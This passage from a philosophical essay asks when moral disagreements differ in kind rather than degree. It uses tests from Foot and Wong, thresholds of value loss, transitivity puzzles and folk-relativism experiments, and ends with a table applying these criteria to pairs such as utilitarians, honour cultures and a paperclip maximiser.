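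This explains better than Davidson's argument why a paperclip maximiser seems to have no morality. Paperclips may help people keep their papers together, but the machine doesn't want them for that reason.

The test is harder to apply to the baby-eaters. Foot's mention of human good would exclude all aliens by definition, so we should let the aliens' own good count. Suppose their babies are so numerous that they would all starve unless the adults ate some of them. We would then recognise the practice as a terrible answer to a moral problem. Now suppose food becomes plentiful but they keep eating babies, and none of them can name anyone who benefits. Their ideal would then be much closer to hand-clasping, although it would still be extremely serious.

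Real moralities also contain rules with no obvious connection to good or harm, such as rules about which foods to avoid or which way a grave should face. A code with one such rule among fifty is still a morality, but a code made up entirely of hand-clasping rules is not. The difference between these codes is a matter of degree, so Foot's test does not give us a sharp boundary between moralities and other codes.

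### When the system does not do what moralities do

Wong offers a different test, based on morality's role in promoting cooperation, reducing harm and helping people order their own motives. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argued that several moralities can be adequate, but that human nature and the purposes of morality exclude many others. For example, he thought any adequate morality would need some norm of reciprocity, since people who help others and never get anything back are likely to stop.

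Wong's test concerns what a whole system of rules does in people's lives, so a code full of strange taboos could pass if keeping them helped people to trust one another. The baby-eaters could pass too, if their practice held their society together. A single paperclip maximiser would fail, because it has nobody to cooperate with and no conflicting motives to put in order.

But a society of paperclip maximisers could pass the test, because it would need property rules much like ours even if each member wanted only paperclips. The test therefore works better for the codes that groups live by than for idealised value functions.

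Neither Foot nor Wong gives us a way to tell one morality from another. An honour culture and a liberal one both have serious rules about good and harm, and rules that help people live together, so both have a morality by either test, whether or not it is the same one.

### When reflection leads in different directions

In the model with two end points, people who start at 0.49 and 0.51 reach different ends, just as two raindrops that fall a metre apart on a mountain ridge can end up in different oceans. If real reflection works this way, a very small difference of degree between two people's starting values can produce a very large difference between their idealised ones.

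This is the most literal way in which a difference of degree could become a difference in kind, and nobody has to choose where the line goes. But the end points on either side of the boundary may be close together. If starting values below 0.5 led to 0.55 and those above it led to 0.6, the boundary would be real but would hardly matter. Its position also depends on the idealisation procedure. And if Oona could have become either a Rawlsian or a utilitarian, depending on which argument she heard first, she starts on the boundary itself.

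We also don't know where any such boundary lies among humans, or whether there is one.

### When the loss is too great

Any level of loss we picked as the point where values start to differ in kind would seem arbitrary. If we picked 50 per cent, B's values would differ in kind from A's if A would lose 51 per cent when B got his way, but not if A would lose 49.

A level of 100 per cent is less arbitrary. If the baseline is an empty universe, B's success is better than nothing for A below this level and worse than nothing above it. This matters a great deal if she has to decide whether to let B take control, but a loss of 99 per cent is still almost as bad for her as a loss of 101 per cent.

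Loss can also differ between the two sides, as we saw with classical and strict negative utilitarians. If we measure a negative utilitarian's loss from an empty universe, the formula gives 0/0, because by her standard no outcome is better. With today's world as her baseline, she loses nothing when the classical utilitarians create pure bliss, while they lose everything when she gets her way. By a 50 per cent threshold, her values would differ in kind from theirs, but not the reverse. This is a sensible way to describe who should be afraid of whom, but a strange way to describe a difference in kind, which has to hold in both directions.

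### Ten small steps

A similarity threshold has another problem, whatever its level. Take the toy model's scale of concern for strangers, which runs from 0 to 1, and suppose that two people have the same morality if their values are within 0.05 of each other. Eleven people stand in a line, with values of 0.28, 0.32, 0.36 and so on up to 0.68. Each differs from the next by only 0.04, so all the neighbours share a morality. But the first and last people differ by 0.4, which is eight times the limit, so they do not share one.

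"The same age as" is *transitive*: if Ann is the same age as Beth and Beth is the same age as Carol, Ann is the same age as Carol. "Within 0.05 of" is not transitive, so if that is what we mean by "has the same morality as", we can't say how many moralities the eleven people have. A group in which everyone shares a morality with everyone else can contain at most two of them, so we need at least six groups. We can form six groups in six ways, depending on who is left alone, and nothing favours one way over the others.

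We could try to repair the definition by saying that people share a morality if a chain of close neighbours connects them. All eleven people then share one. But if the person at 0.48 dies, the chain breaks at a gap of 0.08, and the survivors have two moralities although none of them has changed their mind. We could also divide the scale into fixed bands, such as 0.30 to 0.35. This makes the relation transitive, but people at 0.349 and 0.351 then have different moralities, while people at 0.301 and 0.349 share one.

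Davidson considered the same problem for languages. Perhaps we could translate Saturnian into English, and Saturnians could translate Plutonian into Saturnian, but nobody could translate Plutonian into English. He was not convinced, because we would have to rely on our own translation of what the Saturnians told us to know that they were translating Plutonian. If they said they were translating a language that we couldn't, we would have good reason to wonder whether we had understood them. This reply does not help with the eleven people, because we can compare the first directly with the last, without relying on anyone in between.

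### Vagueness and degrees

We might reply that "the same morality" is vague, as "tall" and "heap" are. Nobody can say which grain turns a few grains of sand into a heap, but heaps still exist. Similarly, a gap of 0.04 could be clearly too small to make two moralities and a gap of 0.4 clearly large enough, even if there is no answer for a gap of 0.1.

This is right, but accepting vagueness is not enough, because the relation defined by the limit of 0.05 was precise and still failed to be transitive. We would also have to accept that "has the same morality as" works like "lives near". We readily accept that a woman can live near her neighbour, and he near a third person, without her living near the third. But nearness doesn't divide a city's residents into separate groups that we could count, so if sameness of morality works the same way, we would have to stop asking how many moralities there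 are.

For many purposes we don't need that number. Schroeder observes that two people who want to be sure they are not talking past each other look for a fixed point they agree on. Different pairs can use different fixed points, so there may be none that everybody accepts. Each of the eleven people could therefore have useful moral arguments with their neighbours, even if the two at the ends agreed on very little.

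A more radical reply is to drop talk of sameness and report only distances. If A is deciding how much to spend to keep B out of power, it helps her to know that she would lose 30 per cent if he gained it, and calling his morality "different" adds nothing. But there is no single distance, since the distance between Rhea and Pia depended on which options they were comparing. Some questions also need a yes or a no. When B reaches a different verdict about euthanasia, that verdict either can or can't be evidence that A has made a mistake. She may put the chance that they are asking the same question at 80 per cent, but that figure measures her confidence, not how much their moralities differ.

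### A shared end point

The difficulty with transitivity disappears if we use an *equivalence relation*, which sorts things into groups that do not overlap. Let *f*(*x*) be the value function that a person with starting values *x* would reach after idealisation, and say that two people with starting values *x* and *y* have the same morality if and only if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*). This relation is transitive because if *f*(*x*) = *f*(*y*) and *f*(*y*) = *f*(*z*), then *f*(*x*) = *f*(*z*). In the model with two end points, the six people from 0.28 to 0.48 share one morality and the five from 0.52 to 0.68 share another. Formal equivalence is transitive for the same reason.

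The two people at 0.48 and 0.52 are close but still fall into different groups. This is less objectionable than it was with fixed bands, because reflection would take them to different places.

But the solution works only if each person has one end point. Suppose Ana could become a utilitarian or a contractualist, depending on the order in which she hears the arguments. Ben could become a contractualist or a virtue ethicist, and Cleo could become a virtue ethicist or a Kantian. If people share a morality when they could reach the same end point, Ana shares one with Ben and Ben shares one with Cleo, but Ana and Cleo don't. We could require two people to have exactly the same set of possible end points, which would make the relation transitive again. Then Ana and her twin would have different moralities if just one of them had an extra, unlikely end point.

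The end points might also be very close without being identical, like those of the utilitarians who disagreed only about which pleasures are best. To count such people as sharing a morality, we have to say how close is close enough, which raises the same problem for end points as the line of eleven people did. A shared end point is a good criterion only if people's values, after reflection, fall into groups with wide gaps between them.

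### Moralities as species

Biologists face a similar problem. There may be no single feature that all tigers have and all other animals lack. A three-legged albino is still a tiger. Boyd, whose theory of reference we met earlier, thought a species is a cluster of features that tend to occur together because something keeps them together, such as interbreeding and common ancestry. He called such kinds *homeostatic property clusters*, and he thought moral goodness was one too.

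We can extend the idea to moralities by treating a morality as a bundle of values, rules and habits of argument that support one another, or that upbringing, gossip and punishment hold together. Where there are no police, for example, a man who cares about his reputation has more reason to answer insults, and answering them is easier if his cousins stand by him. Concern for reputation, readiness to fight and loyalty to kin might therefore appear and disappear together, and we could call the whole bundle an honour morality even if some people who held it cared little about their cousins.

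On this approach, whether two people share a morality depends on how their population is distributed and what keeps it that way, not just on how far apart the two are. If a thousand people are spread evenly from 0.28 to 0.68, and nothing draws them towards any part of the range, they have one morality that varies a lot. If instead half of them gather around 0.3 and half around 0.65, and each group's schools and neighbours pull back people who drift away, there are two moralities, even if a few people fall in between. A woman at 0.3 and a man at 0.65 are equally far apart in both populations, but their moralities differ in kind only in the second.

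The transitivity problem sometimes arises for species too. Greenish warblers live in a chain of populations around the Tibetan Plateau. Neighbouring populations interbreed, but the two forms at the ends of the chain, which meet in Siberia, mostly do not. Such cases are unusual among animals, but moralities may well form chains more often than birds do, since people can learn values from anyone they meet.

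The approach suits actual communities better than idealised people. Gossip and punishment keep a community's values similar partly by discouraging people from thinking things through, and idealisation would remove much of their influence. Clusters might then persist only if reflection leads people with different starting values to similar conclusions, in which case a cluster of idealised values would just be a group with nearly the same end point. I would therefore use clusters to count the moralities people live by, and end points to count the ones they would have after idealisation, though there may be no definite number of either.

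### What people say about distant disagreements

Ordinary people may already see a dispute as different in kind when the two sides are far enough apart. Sarkissian, Park and colleagues tested this in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), using the method that Khoo and Knobe later borrowed. They gave 223 students in New York the story about Dylan and his new knife, and another about a man who kills his youngest child because he finds the child unattractive. In both cases, a classmate thinks the act is wrong and another judge thinks it is permissible. Depending on the participant, this other judge was a fellow student, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a "Pentar", an extraterrestrial much like a paperclip maximiser, which has no interest in friendship or love and mainly wants to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

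Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that at least one of the two judges must be wrong. The average was 5.4 for the fellow student, 4.4 for the tribesman and 3.2 for the Pentar.

Further studies ruled out some simple explanations. A group of 151 students in Singapore showed a weaker form of the same pattern, so it is not just a habit of American students. When 61 students saw all three cases side by side, their averages were 5.2, 4.3 and 3.7, which suggests they thought the cases deserved different answers. The answers depended on who was judging the killer, and changing him from an American to an Algerian had no overall effect.

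The participants were less relativist about facts than about morality. In a study of 88 students, the classmate and the tribesman disagreed either about moral cases, such as a man who robs the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, or about facts, such as whether pasta grows on trees. The average agreement that one of them must be wrong was 3.3 for the moral cases and 5.5 for the factual ones. In a final study, participants did not regard the two moral opinions as equally reasonable. They tended to deny that either party's belief had to be incorrect (2.9), but leaned slightly towards saying that one of the two had no good reason for it (4.4).

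The basic result has held up. *Folk Moral Relativism*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists a 2018 replication by Cova and colleagues that found an effect in the same direction. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk Moral Objectivism*, then repeated the experiment with 615 American adults and got averages of 5.8, 4.9 and 4.3. The decline was similar, but this time even the average for the Pentar was slightly above the midpoint.

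Sousa and colleagues doubt that the decline shows relativism, because they suspected that participants thought the tribesman and the Pentar had misunderstood what happened. A tribesman might suppose that the stabbing was part of a ritual, in which case he and the classmate would be judging different acts. When the researchers asked, participants were much less sure that the distant judges understood that the victim did not want to be hurt. Average agreement that the judge understood this was 5.7 for the classmate, 4.5 for the tribesman and 3.4 for the Pentar. Participants who assumed that the judge understood were more likely to say that someone must be wrong. But the judge's origin still made a difference after the researchers allowed for that assumption.

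They then rewrote the stories to make clear that Dylan's victim was innocent and unwilling and that the murdered child was healthy, and let participants choose between three answers. When the other judge was American, 82 per cent said that only the judge who condemned the act was correct. This fell to 74 per cent when the other judge was from the Amazon and 53 per cent when it was an alien. In a further study, they varied what the alien was like. If it felt neither pain nor friendship and did not understand that people hate being stabbed, 48 per cent said that only the human was correct. If it lacked those feelings but did understand this, the figure rose to 70 per cent, almost as high as the 74 per cent for an alien with feelings like ours.

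This is good evidence that part of the original effect came from doubts about whether the two judges had the same act in mind. But the rewritten stories also left out the pentagons. An alien that feels pleasure, pain and friendship as we do, and only differs in approving of one stabbing, is not very different from us. Even the alien with no feelings has no rival goal that we know of. So these experiments don't show what people would say about a creature that understood everything and cared only about pentagons, which is the case that matters for a difference in kind.

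The averages fall fairly steadily as the judges get more distant, with no sudden drop, but this doesn't mean that individuals change their minds gradually. In the first experiment, the standard deviation within each condition was more than 2 points on a seven-point scale. The average of 3.2 for the Pentar must therefore combine people who were fairly sure that someone was wrong with people who were fairly sure that nobody had to be wrong. People were also split on the three-way choice. For the alien, 53 per cent thought that only the human was correct, 28 per cent thought both were, and 19 per cent thought there was no truth of the matter. In their summary of the wider research, Moss et al. (2025) also report that people differ about which moral issues are objective, and that the same person may treat some issues as objective and others as relative. Ordinary people therefore do not agree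 about the distance, if there is one, at which a moral dispute becomes a mere difference.

### Five pairs

The table applies the six thresholds to five pairs. "Yes" means that the pair differs in kind by that threshold. I assume that no argument would move the baby-eaters and that their practice helps to hold their society together. The last row uses a loss of 50 per cent. The baseline is an empty universe for everyone except the negative utilitarian, whose baseline is today's world.

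Some of the entries are guesses. Many people on both sides of the abortion dispute may, like Bob, hold beliefs that more information would change. The two sides also agree on much else that makes a society good, so probably neither would lose half the value of the future if the other decided everything, unless it thinks abortion outweighs nearly everything else. Classical and negative utilitarians may already agree on all the relevant facts, though philosophers occasionally change sides. Honour and liberal cultures get "probably not" in the first row because fully informed members of each might come to see the appeal of the other's values.

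| Threshold | Disputants over abortion | Classical and negative utilitarians | Honour culture and liberal culture | Humans and baby-eating aliens | Humans and a paperclip maximiser |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fact or argument could move either side | Probably not | Perhaps | Probably not | Yes, by assumption | Yes |
| Nobody could interpret the other's values | No | No | No | No | No |
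| The content is not recognisably moral | No | No | No | Yes, if the practice benefits nobody | Yes |
| The system does not do what moralities do | No | No | No | No, by assumption | Yes, for a single machine |
| Starting values lie on different sides of a boundary in reflection | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, if they reflect as we do | Yes, if it reflects on its aim at all |
| One side would lose more than 50 per cent | Probably not | Yes for the classical utilitarian, no for the negative one | Probably not | Depends on what else the aliens' world contains | Yes, for both |
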